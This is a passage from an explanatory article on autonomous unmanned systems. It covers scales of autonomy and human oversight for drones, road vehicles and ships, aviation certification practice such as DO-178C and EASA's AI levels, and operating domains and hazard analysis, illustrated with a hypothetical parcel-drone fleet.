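# Autonomous unmanned systems: levels of autonomy, safety assurance and certification

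## What autonomous unmanned systems are and why they are hard to certify

An unmanned system is a vehicle or machine with no person aboard to operate it, together with its control station and the links between the two. Examples include delivery drones, driverless taxis, survey boats and some military machines. A driverless taxi counts even with passengers in the back, because none of them operates it. Many of these machines now find their way, avoid obstacles and choose what to do next without a person commanding their movement as it happens or approving each action beforehand. An authority usually has to judge whether such a machine is safe enough before it goes into service, but the methods for doing so were developed for hand-written software and a trained person at the controls.

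### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A person steers a remotely controlled machine from elsewhere. An automatic system needs no steering, but it follows fixed rules for situations its designers foresaw. An autonomous system selects its own actions in situations nobody listed in advance.

| | Air | Road | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A quadcopter that a pilot flies by radio around a damaged roof | A car that a driver in an office steers over a video link | Reach Remote 1, a Norwegian inspection vessel that staff run from shore |
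| Automation | A mapping drone that flies a stored list of points over a field | A shuttle bus that follows magnets in its own lane | A survey boat that runs pre-programmed lines over the seabed |
| Autonomy | A delivery drone that picks a place to lower a parcel in an unfamiliar garden | A robotaxi in city traffic | Genbu, a Japanese container ship that plans its own way around other vessels |

Sources differ on where automation ends and autonomy begins. London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains without drivers, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts it as an autonomous system because it operates independently of human control. Under the definitions above, however, it is automatic, because barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic. The paper also describes a narrower idea of autonomy that better fits newer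 machines, which work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly visible, and towards goals that nobody has fully specified. For example, a person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the designers of a driverless car have to leave that task to a computer.

Published labels are a poor guide to how autonomous or unmanned a system is, particularly at sea. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes the 24-metre Reach Remote 1 as "fully autonomous", but the owner's announcement, Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), refers to a permit to operate entirely remotely. An autonomous ship may also carry a crew. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls voyages of the 134.9-metre Genbu "crewless", while the foundation's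 *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) presents the same ship as a way to reduce its crew's workload. The foundation rates its ships at "Level 4", a grade it borrowed from the autonomy scale for cars because the definitions for ships were still under discussion.

### The chain from sensing to control

In a hypothetical fleet of parcel drones, each 15 kg aircraft cruises over suburbs at 25 m/s (90 km/h). It flies beyond visual line of sight, so nobody on the ground keeps it in view. One remote human supervisor watches 20 aircraft and can intervene in some of their actions. At the customer's address, a neural network chooses where to drop the parcel.

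McDermid and colleagues describe any such machine as working in a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Engineers more often call these sensing, perception, planning and control. On the drone, sensing produces raw readings such as air pressure, satellite position and a camera image of a garden. Perception uses the pressure to calculate altitude, correcting for temperature and weather, and uses the image to make a rough map of lawn, path, pond and people. The readings and interpretations together form the world model, which is the only information the drone has for making decisions. Planning picks a drop point and a way to reach it. Control sends commands to the motors and the parcel release, the aircraft moves, the camera image changes, and the cycle starts again.

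Engineers can build each step from written rules. A rule for the drop point might accept any green, level patch at least three metres from anything tall. It would also accept a pond covered in duckweed, but an engineer investigating the error could find the line of code responsible and change it. To build a learned component instead, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, engineers collect photographs of gardens and mark the good drop points. A training program then adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the marks. The engineers hope the network will also do well on gardens outside the collection. If it picks the pond, they cannot trace the error to a line of code as they could with a written rule.

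Mistakes can enter the chain in two places, and McDermid and colleagues analyse them separately. The world model may be wrong, as with the pond, or the decision may be bad even though the world model is perfect, as when a drone correctly identifies a dog and lowers the parcel beside it. Analysing them separately requires an intermediate world model that someone can inspect.

### From radio control to single models

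People did the perception and planning for early unmanned machines. Nikola Tesla steered a model boat by radio in New York in 1898, and in the 1930s British gunners practised on radio-controlled target aircraft called Queen Bees. Later machines followed programmed routes, which moved a little of the planning on board. American reconnaissance drones flew preset courses during the Vietnam War, and satellite navigation later made it easy to store a route as a list of coordinates. Such a machine heads for the next point on the list even if a new obstacle, such as a crane, is there.

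Stanley, the Stanford University car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, used machine learning to tell drivable ground from rough ground. After 2012, neural networks with many layers came to do much of the object recognition in camera images. In *Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2017) surveyed the field and called unmanned autonomous systems one of the most important applications of artificial intelligence (AI). They sorted the technology into seven areas: AI, unmanned road vehicles, unmanned aircraft, service robots, space robots, marine robots, and unmanned workshops and plants.

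In the most recent designs, one model covers most of the chain. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van with a small neural network in the late 1980s, but the approach reached large numbers of ordinary cars only in 2024, when Tesla released driver-assistance software in which a single network, trained on video clips, turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla says the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. A driver still had to watch the road. Drones may go further. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 47 specialists, describes agents built on large language models that could move between an aircraft, a ground station and a data centre during a single mission.

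This last stage is an advance, but it also has a drawback for assessors. A single model need not contain a human-readable world model, and without one it is much harder to tell a perception error from a bad decision.

### Deployment in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to the research company FutureSearch, its paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo still gave the figure as "over half a million" in November, but its cars' driverless mileage rose over the same months, from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million.

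*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from the state's regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, and reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Miles matter more than rides for safety, because an empty car can hit a cyclist as easily as a full one.

In the air, Zipline (2026), an American delivery company, reported more than 2.5 million drone deliveries by July, a million of them in the previous year, and over 135 million autonomous miles "without a safety incident". These figures come from the company's own press release, which doesn't define "autonomous" or "safety incident", so they are better evidence of scale than of safety. Butler and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration forecast of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, about three times the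 present number.

Few ships are autonomous so far. Four Japanese vessels had passed government inspection as autonomous ships by March 2026: the ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the vehicle and cargo carrier Hokuren Maru No. 2. In February, Reach Subsea (2026) announced full Norwegian approval for Reach Remote 1, which had until then worked under temporary permission. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the electric cargo vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still carried two people in July while it waited for final approval. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) considers the crewless ocean freighter a longer-term prospect and sees the present market in small craft that survey seabeds and inspect pipelines and cables. Many of these craft are remotely controlled or automatic rather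 than autonomous, so a count of unmanned vessels would overstate the number of autonomous ones.

### How conventional certification works

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets stated requirements. It is particularly strict in civil aviation, whose main software standard, DO-178C, illustrates the reasoning well. The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same standard as ED-12C. An authority might not require all of it for a 15 kg drone, and cars and ships have their own standards, but much of safety engineering shares the practice of tracing software back to requirements.

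The first step is to assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software only 26. Developers then write requirements in layers. The upper layer states what the software must do, and the lower layer gives enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Every requirement must be traceable to code, and all code to a requirement. Code without a requirement needs an explanation, since it might do something nobody asked for.

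Testers also start from the requirements. They write and run tests for each one, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code was not exercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Suppose the parcel drone must abandon the delivery if the battery is low or the wind is too strong, provided that the parcel is still on board. This rule has three true-or-false conditions, which make eight combinations. At Level A the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, and four well-chosen tests are enough for that. An assessor can read the rule, the code and the four results in a few minutes.

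No set of requirements is complete, and conventional aviation relies on a qualified person to handle what the designers missed. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese shortly after take-off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The checklist for that failure assumed it would happen at cruising altitude, where the crew would have far more time. The pilots got through part of it and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Pilots have their own licences, training and medical checks, so an authority certifying an airliner can count on someone competent in the cockpit.

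### What gives way when the behaviour is learned

Tracing is the first thing to fail. The top requirement for the parcel drone's network is easy to write: choose a clear, dry, level place away from people and animals. The requirements below it can't be written, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a person or a pond looks like. If somebody could, a programmer would write the rule and the network would not need training. The labelled photographs take the place of the missing requirements. The code can still be traced well enough, but it consists mostly of multiplications and additions that would be the same for a network trained to find ponds. This network finds lawns because of its weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement.

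For the same reason, testing provides much weaker evidence. A handful of photographs may exercise every line of the code, so full coverage is easy to achieve and proves very little. Testing every input is impossible. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>24,082</sup>. That figure overstates the problem, since nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle and only a tiny share look like gardens. But nobody can list the images that do, and a correct answer on one garden does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. Four tests were enough to cover the battery rule, but a thousand photographs are only a sample of the possible inputs and can support only statistical conclusions.

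Butler and colleagues find the same mismatch between learning systems and a process that relies on predefined requirements and fixed sets of tests. They emphasize the difficulty of systems that keep changing after approval, which is real, but a network with frozen weights has the tracing problem too. They also write that deep learning models may give different outputs for identical inputs. Engineers can largely prevent this by fixing the weights, software and hardware, but different outputs for nearly identical inputs are harder to rule out.

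The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formally took up the question in April 2021 with their joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It reviews existing standards for airborne and ground-based systems, assesses whether they are compatible with the usual way of developing machine learning, and sets out what a new standard would need. Later work on learning assurance, meaning planned evidence that a learned component works as intended on unseen data, tries to meet those needs.

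McDermid and colleagues argue that the established principles of safety engineering, such as searching for any single fault that could make the whole system fail, still apply to autonomous systems, but that the methods need additions. This seems right for the parcel drone, because its motors, battery, radio and flight-control code can be assessed conventionally and the network is only one component among many. The argument is harder to apply to a vehicle in which one model covers most of the chain, because much less is left to assess conventionally.

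McDermid and colleagues see the main difficulty as transferring decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the world, and they rank this above machine learning. A system made entirely of written rules would have the same problem. A pilot who arrived over a garden and found a wedding in progress could decide what to do without a requirement about weddings. Without the pilot, designers have to foresee the case, include it in the training data, or accept the risk. Familiar failures, such as loss of propulsion or of the radio link, also become more serious because nobody is on board to manage them.

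The remote supervisor replaces only part of what the pilot did. Butler and colleagues describe how drone operations are moving from one operator per aircraft to one for many, and then to a few operators who share a large fleet. They imagine one person in charge of fifty delivery drones who intervenes only when an aircraft meets something beyond its verified abilities. That arrangement works if the aircraft raises an alert in those situations, but its designers are least likely to have prepared it for them. Suppose the network in the illustrative fleet gives a high score to a picnic blanket with a child asleep under it, because the blanket is flat and dry. The aircraft sends no alert, and the supervisor, who has 19 other aircraft to watch, may not notice.

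## Classifying a system by who can intervene

The evidence that the parcel drones' owner must produce depends partly on how much power the supervisor has over the 20 aircraft. Engineers and regulators usually express this power as a level on a scale. Most scales rank systems by what a person can still stop or change, but several also include other factors, such as the difficulty of the mission or whether anyone is aboard.

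Many people use three looser terms instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, defines them as follows. A person is in the loop if the machine prepares an action and waits for explicit approval. A person is on the loop if the machine acts without waiting, within limits that someone authorised beforehand, and the person can veto or halt the action as it happens. A person is out of the loop if they learn of the action afterwards or never. The paper limits on-the-loop control to reversible actions with bounded consequences, which would exclude a drone lowering a parcel onto somebody.

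### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in 1978. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) notes, they devised it for undersea vehicles that people operated from a distance. It takes one decision at a time and ranks how the person and the computer share it. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

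1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own programming calls for that.
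10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Level 6 is the last level at which the person can prevent an action. The higher levels differ in how much the person is told about it. Knowing more helps them repair the damage or stop the next action.

The 2000 paper's main contribution was to split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. These correspond closely to the drone's chain of sensing, perception, planning and control. Each function and each task can have its own level, a point that *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) repeats in its review of the field. For instance, a drone might photograph and map a garden without help, while a person chooses the drop point.

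### Scales for unmanned systems, cars and ships

In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). This framework scores a machine on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Only the independence score concerns who can intervene. A robot lawnmower scores high on independence because it works for hours without help, but low on the other two because its task is simple and its lawn has a boundary. A bomb-disposal robot on rubble could score low on independence and high on the other two. Users can combine the scores into one number from 0 to 10, but the separate scores are more useful.

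For road vehicles the standard scale is J3016, from SAE International, which divides the work of driving between a person and a system:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed.
- **Level 2:** it does both, and the driver watches the road throughout.
- **Level 3:** it does all the driving in stated conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.
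- **Level 4:** it also handles its own failures in those conditions by reaching a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, so nobody has to be ready to take over.
- **Level 5:** it does the same in any conditions a human driver could manage.

The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed a feature to do, and nobody measures it, so a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 even if it drives badly. Tesla's 2024 software was at Level 2 because a driver had to watch the road, and Waymo's driverless cars are at Level 4.

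The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018 so that it could check its treaties against them before writing a code for autonomous ships. A Degree 1 ship has a crew and some automated functions. A Degree 2 ship is controlled remotely with seafarers aboard, and a Degree 3 ship is controlled remotely without them. A Degree 4 ship's own system makes decisions and acts on them. The degrees therefore depend on both where people are and who makes the decisions, and the IMO warned that they were not a hierarchy. Reach Remote 1, which staff operate from shore, fits Degree 3. The container ship Genbu is harder to place because it plans its own way around other vessels, as at Degree 4, but can carry a crew, as at Degree 1.

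Other bodies have produced their own scales for ships. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) list Levels of Control from 0 to 5, which Britain's defence maritime regulator has adopted; Lloyd's Register's levels from AL0 to AL6; and operating modes from the classification society DNV, which run from remote control to full autonomy. A fully autonomous ship could be "Degree 4", "LoC 5", "AL6" or "FA", depending on the scale. Barker and colleagues attribute the variety to the difficulty of finding one framework that suits every party and both current and future systems.

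### EASA's six levels

Schemes for aircraft used to be simpler. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) divided unmanned flight into manually piloted, supervised and autonomous operation. It noted that the UN's civil aviation body did not expect fully autonomous flight in the foreseeable future. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a finer scheme in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A concept paper has no legal force, but it shows applicants early what the agency is likely to expect.

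EASA applies the scheme only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. It ranks them by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Oversight | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps the person acquire or analyse information | None named, because the person decides | Full |
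| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the person make a decision | None named, because the person decides | Full |
| 2A | Human–AI cooperation | Makes decisions under direction and carries out actions automatically | Directed | Full |
| 2B | Human–AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Supervised | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with a person as safeguard | Safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting |
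| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with nobody involved | Non-supervised | Not applicable |

Under directed oversight, the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under supervised oversight, the person can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently, and the person and the system maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Under safeguarded oversight, the person oversees the operation but can override only selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it. They may then take back partial or full authority, depending on what has happened and on the operator's procedures. Under non-supervised operation, nobody is there to override the system.

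These words have narrower meanings than in everyday English, so a remote supervisor may well provide "safeguarded" and not "supervised" oversight.

In EASA's examples, software that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at level 1B. A system that lands an aircraft automatically, while the pilot can still abandon the landing, is at level 2A. A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and reallocates tasks during the flight is at level 2B. At level 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

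### Where oversight changes

The person's job changes at three thresholds, whatever the levels on either side are called.

The first change is from approving the system's actions to monitoring them. An inattentive person halts the operation if the system needs approval, but lets the action go ahead if the system acts unless someone stops it. EASA places this change roughly between levels 1B and 2A. The boundary is blurred because level 2A also covers systems that automatically carry out a course of action the person has chosen.

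The second threshold separates a person who can intervene in every action from one who intervenes only on an alert. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for level 2, so this threshold lies between 2B and 3A. Beyond it, the person relies on the system to detect when intervention is needed, and has no practical chance to correct a mistake that triggers no alert, such as the one about the picnic blanket.

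The third threshold separates 3A, where an end user is present, from 3B, where there is none. Issue 02 defined the boundary solely by this criterion and left the refinement for later.

| Change in the person's role | Sheridan and Verplank | SAE J3016 | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From approving to monitoring | 5 to 6 | No equivalent | 1B to 2A |
| From intervening in every action to intervening on an alert | 8 to 9 | 2 to 3 | 2B to 3A |
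| From intervening on an alert to no person | 9 to 10 | 3 to 4 | 3A to 3B |

The matches are approximate. J3016 has no approval stage because driving is continuous and a person could not approve each steering movement. Its Level 4 also permits a person to help remotely, as long as safety does not depend on their taking over. The IMO's degrees do not separate these thresholds, since they go from remote control at Degree 3 to full autonomy at Degree 4 with no supervised stage between.

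A system's place on the scale does not guarantee that the person responsible for intervening can do so. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person also needs training, alerts and means of override and recovery.

### Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03

The 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. EASA's 2023 AI roadmap had listed the certification of advanced automation as an issue still to address, and the agency took it up in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It published the proposal on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) described level 3 as covering new types of operation in which the human end user is present remotely or not at all. The September conference paper describes automated operations "with limited or no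 real-time human end-user intervention". It also includes a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the document's opening chapters, the AI at level 3 has full authority to make and carry out decisions, but 3A and 3B differ in whether a person is there to step in. The post also describes two new kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA designed both to meet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

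Remote oversight is close to what Issue 02 already called safeguarded. Delegated oversight, which presumably serves 3B, is a much larger step because it counts a machine's work as human oversight. Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons while a system is in use, so EASA will need to explain how a machine can satisfy it. A machine overseer trained on the same garden photographs as the drone's network could also make the same mistake about the picnic blanket, so its value depends on how independent it is of that network.

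Responsibility is also unsettled. Under Issue 02, the end user stays accountable for operations at level 2, and EASA expected the transfer of authority at level 3 to need separate consideration. In September 2026, EASA still listed "who remains responsible" under advanced automation as a question for authorities to raise with applicants. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that, for software, a named party answers for the outcome at every level, including when people are out of the loop.

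Binding rules are further behind. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's first proposed AI regulations, from November 2025, cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. Applicants for level 3 systems have only the draft concept paper for guidance.

### The parcel-drone fleet on each scale

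An assessor needs more detail to classify the illustrative fleet, so suppose that in normal operation the aircraft never wait for approval. The supervisor sees all 20 on a map and can order any of them to hold, turn back or land. If the network gives even its best drop point a low score, the aircraft sends an alert with a picture of that point, and the supervisor approves the point or cancels the delivery. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the aircraft flies home with the parcel. The SAE and IMO entries below are analogies, because neither scale applies to aircraft.

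| Scale | The fleet's place | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for the drop point | 9 normally, 5 after an alert | Whether the person approves the choice or hears of it only if there is a problem |
| The four functions | High for all four; after an alert, the decision returns to the person | Which function the assessor looks at |
| ALFUS | High independence, a fairly simple mission, a difficult environment | How the assessor measures and weights each axis |
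| SAE J3016 | Level 4 | Whether the aircraft can end the flight safely if nobody answers |
| IMO | Degree 4, or none | Whether a remote person's power to intervene rules out Degree 4 |
| EASA | 3A | Whether the person can intervene in every action or only on an alert |

A small design change can move the fleet on one scale but not on another. If the aircraft hovered over the garden until the supervisor answered, a safe outcome would depend on a person, so the fleet would drop to Level 3 by analogy with the SAE scale but remain at EASA's Level 3A.

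The drones' IMO classification depends on whose description of Degree 4 the assessor uses. They fit the IMO's description, a ship whose operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself. They do not fit Barker and colleagues' description, operation without crew or remote human intervention, because the supervisor can turn a drone back. They do not fit Degree 3 either, because nobody steers them remotely.

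The owner would have a weak case for level 2B under EASA's scheme, even though the supervisor can order any aircraft to hold at any time. Level 2B requires a person who actively monitors the system, shares its picture of the situation and can intervene in every action, but this supervisor sees only a dot on a map unless an alert arrives. EASA places its example of a drone fleet at level 3A and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. To reach level 2, the owner would have to give the supervisor a real opportunity to check every drop, and probably fewer aircraft to watch.

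EASA's scheme classifies only the part of the system that uses machine learning. If the owner replaced the network with a written rule for finding flat green patches, the drop system would have no AI level, even though the supervisor would have exactly as much power as before.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, argued in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels of autonomy draw attention to the computer when designers should be looking at how it works with its operator. In slides on the study, the board advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The board defines autonomy, as quoted in Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. This definition helps to explain the advice.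 A delivery drone could choose its drop point autonomously but not which customers it serves, so a single number for the whole aircraft means little.

The board proposed a framework that identifies which thinking tasks to delegate to the computer and which to the human, and makes the trade-offs visible. It also expected coordination between roles to become the critical issue as individual machines grew more autonomous. For the parcel fleet, designers would have to decide what the aircraft, the supervisor and the dispatch office each do during cruise, at the drop and after an alert. They would also have to acknowledge the main trade-off, which is that each extra aircraft per supervisor saves money but leaves less attention for the others.

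*Autonomy Design and Operations in Aviation* (2019), from the standards organisation ASTM International, gives ASTM committees a framework for deciding which requirements should apply to an increasingly autonomous system by weighing the risks and safety benefits in a particular operation. A later ASTM white paper, which AVweb summarises in *ASTM Publishes White Paper On UAS Airworthiness Standards*, applies similar reasoning to rules written for pilots. Designers identify the safety intent behind a rule and show that automation can meet it. For example, the intent behind requiring a warning light that the pilot can see may be that something responds to the fault in time, which software could do.

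JARUS, a group of national drone regulators, has published a method for discussing the progressive automation of individual functions, according to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*. For military aircraft, *Concept for an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)* (2020) proposes a similar breakdown into tasks to determine how much supervision is acceptable. Each task has an objective, a description and performance standards. The proposal keeps levels of autonomy but ties them to the supervision each task needs.

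A system's level of autonomy can also change during a mission, which makes it harder to assign the system a single level. Barker and colleagues expect most maritime systems in the near term to combine supervised autonomy with remote or direct control, and to move between levels even on one voyage. The parcel drone changes level during a single delivery, when an alert moves the choice of drop point from level 9 to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

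EASA accepts that levels of automation can change in operation, with the phase of flight or after a failure. Its AI level stays fixed at the highest capability the system offers, because it has a different purpose, which is to help determine the assurance objectives the applicant has to meet. Even if the parcel fleet's owner promised that the supervisor would approve every drop for the first three months, the network would still need the evidence for 3A as long as the product EASA was assessing could also make drops without approval. This prevents an applicant from getting a lighter assessment by pointing to the system's most closely supervised mode.

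*ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for robots, goes further and treats the level as a permission that a robot can lose. Its levels run from A0, for remote operation, to A5, for open autonomy. It provides no route to approval at A5, on the grounds that the available evidence cannot yet support operation without supervision or limits. A robot that fails the conditions of its permission is suspended and drops one level without a human decision. It can move up a level only with new evidence. Evidence from an easier class of environment does not count towards a harder one.

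The two sides disagree less than the board's advice suggests. Before EASA's applicants classify a system, they must document the operating scenarios and show how the person and the system divide the tasks in each. This covers much of the function-by-function analysis that the critics want, and the level summarizes it. The board's objection holds for design work, since an engineer can't tell from "3A" what the supervisor should see when an alert arrives. A fixed level is more useful for deciding how much evidence an applicant must provide, because a coarse category is harder to negotiate down.

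The summary can still mislead if the applicant chooses the wrong tasks. EASA advises against splitting a system into small functions, because people were never meant to supervise some of them and the resulting level would be too high. In the parcel fleet, "deliver the parcel" is 3A, but "estimate the height of the grass" would be 3B because nobody oversees it. An assessor should therefore read the list of tasks before accepting the level. The level also does not reflect how much harm a failure could do, so EASA sets a separate assurance level for that. A network that sorts delivery photographs without supervision could have a higher AI level than the one that chooses where to lower a parcel, but be far less dangerous.

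## Setting operating limits, hazards and a safety target

The parcel drones' owner knows from Level 3A roughly how much evidence EASA will expect, but not what the evidence has to show. The owner must first write down where and how the aircraft will fly, then work out what could go wrong there and decide how often that may happen. The operating limits come first because they determine which hazards apply. For example, ice on the propellers is a hazard only if the aircraft may fly in icing conditions.

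### The concept of operations and the operating domain

A concept of operations describes how people will use a system, from routine trips to emergencies. For drones, the outline in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) covers the flight locations, maximum height and speed, whether anyone keeps the aircraft in view, the type of aircraft, and limits on weather and time of day.

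The operator also has to plan for flights that go off course. A drone normally stays inside a volume that EASA calls the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds it, where the crew or the software tries to bring a straying aircraft back or land it safely. A ground risk buffer surrounds the area beneath both volumes, and an aircraft that is out of control should come down inside this buffer.

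The operational design domain turns this description into conditions that someone can check, so "good weather" might become wind below 10 m/s and no more than light rain. Separate ranges are not enough, because conditions interact. A drone that holds its position in a 10 m/s wind when empty may drift when carrying a bulky parcel on its line.

If a system has a learned component, EASA wants two descriptions of operating conditions. Its 2024 concept paper calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and keeps the term operational design domain for those of the learned component. Aircraft designers already record the operating conditions for a whole aircraft, but less formally than EASA wants for AI and without the detail engineers need to choose training data.

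The parcel drone's operational domain might permit flight in light rain. The network's domain has to specify how that rain affects the camera image, such as through drops on the lens and glare from wet paving. It also has to include conditions that hardly affect the rest of the aircraft, such as the angle of the sun or snow on the lawn. If snow is left off the list, nobody will notice that the training data contains no snowy gardens.

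### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts usually write the domain early in development, when they may not know how conditions such as height, speed and visibility combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derived it from records instead. Their method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. A bell-shaped function around the point gives a score of 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If α<sub>i</sub>(x) is the score that recorded point i gives to a new condition x, the combined score is:

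α(x) = 1 − (1 − α<sub>1</sub>(x)) × (1 − α<sub>2</sub>(x)) × … × (1 − α<sub>N</sub>(x))

A condition scores high if it lies very close to one recorded point or fairly close to several. Two scores of 0.5, for example, combine to 0.75. The bells are wider where the records are dense and narrower around isolated points, so one odd record does not add a large region to the domain. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used records they had held back to set the threshold, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of good conditions. If engineers know that some conditions lie outside the domain, the program narrows the most influential bells until those conditions score below a limit.

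The method was tested on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose true domain was already known. The vertical part had 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal part 385,925. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of good conditions, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the domain, compared with 79% of all vertical test conditions and 74% of all horizontal ones. But the method accepted only 59% of the vertical conditions that belonged and 46% of the horizontal ones, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

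In a separate test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical domain. A simpler method, which draws the tightest convex shape around the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the points in the gap. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, which fell to 0.6% when it had points from the gap as counterexamples.

Most of these errors are on the cautious side, but Christensen and colleagues warn that the method identifies conditions with many records, which are not necessarily safe. Ponds would be inside the parcel fleet's domain if it had delivered to gardens with ponds for a year and avoided accidents by luck, and snow would be outside if it had never flown in winter. The method is therefore most useful as a check on the experts' list. Where the two disagree, either the fleet has no experience of a condition or the experts have misjudged it.

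### Hazards that start with a failure

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions, such as a parcel hanging above a garden where people can walk underneath. Safety engineers have long identified hazards by looking for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what would happen if each part broke. In fault tree analysis, they start from the harm and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

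Suppose the harm is a parcel landing on a person. One branch of the tree leads to a camera that freezes and keeps sending an old picture of an empty lawn. The software checks the age of each picture, so that check must also fail for the frozen camera to cause the harm. If the camera freezes on one drop in 10,000 and the check misses one frozen picture in 1,000, both happen on one drop in 10 million. These figures are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. A power fault that froze the camera and stopped the software's clock would make the combination much more likely.

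The fault tree does not include the case of a child asleep under the picnic blanket, in which the camera, the network and the winch all work as designed and the parcel still lands on the child.

### Hazards without a failure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which people or components command each part of the system and what information they get back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these to the command "lower the parcel".

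| How the command becomes unsafe | Example at the drop site |
|---|---|
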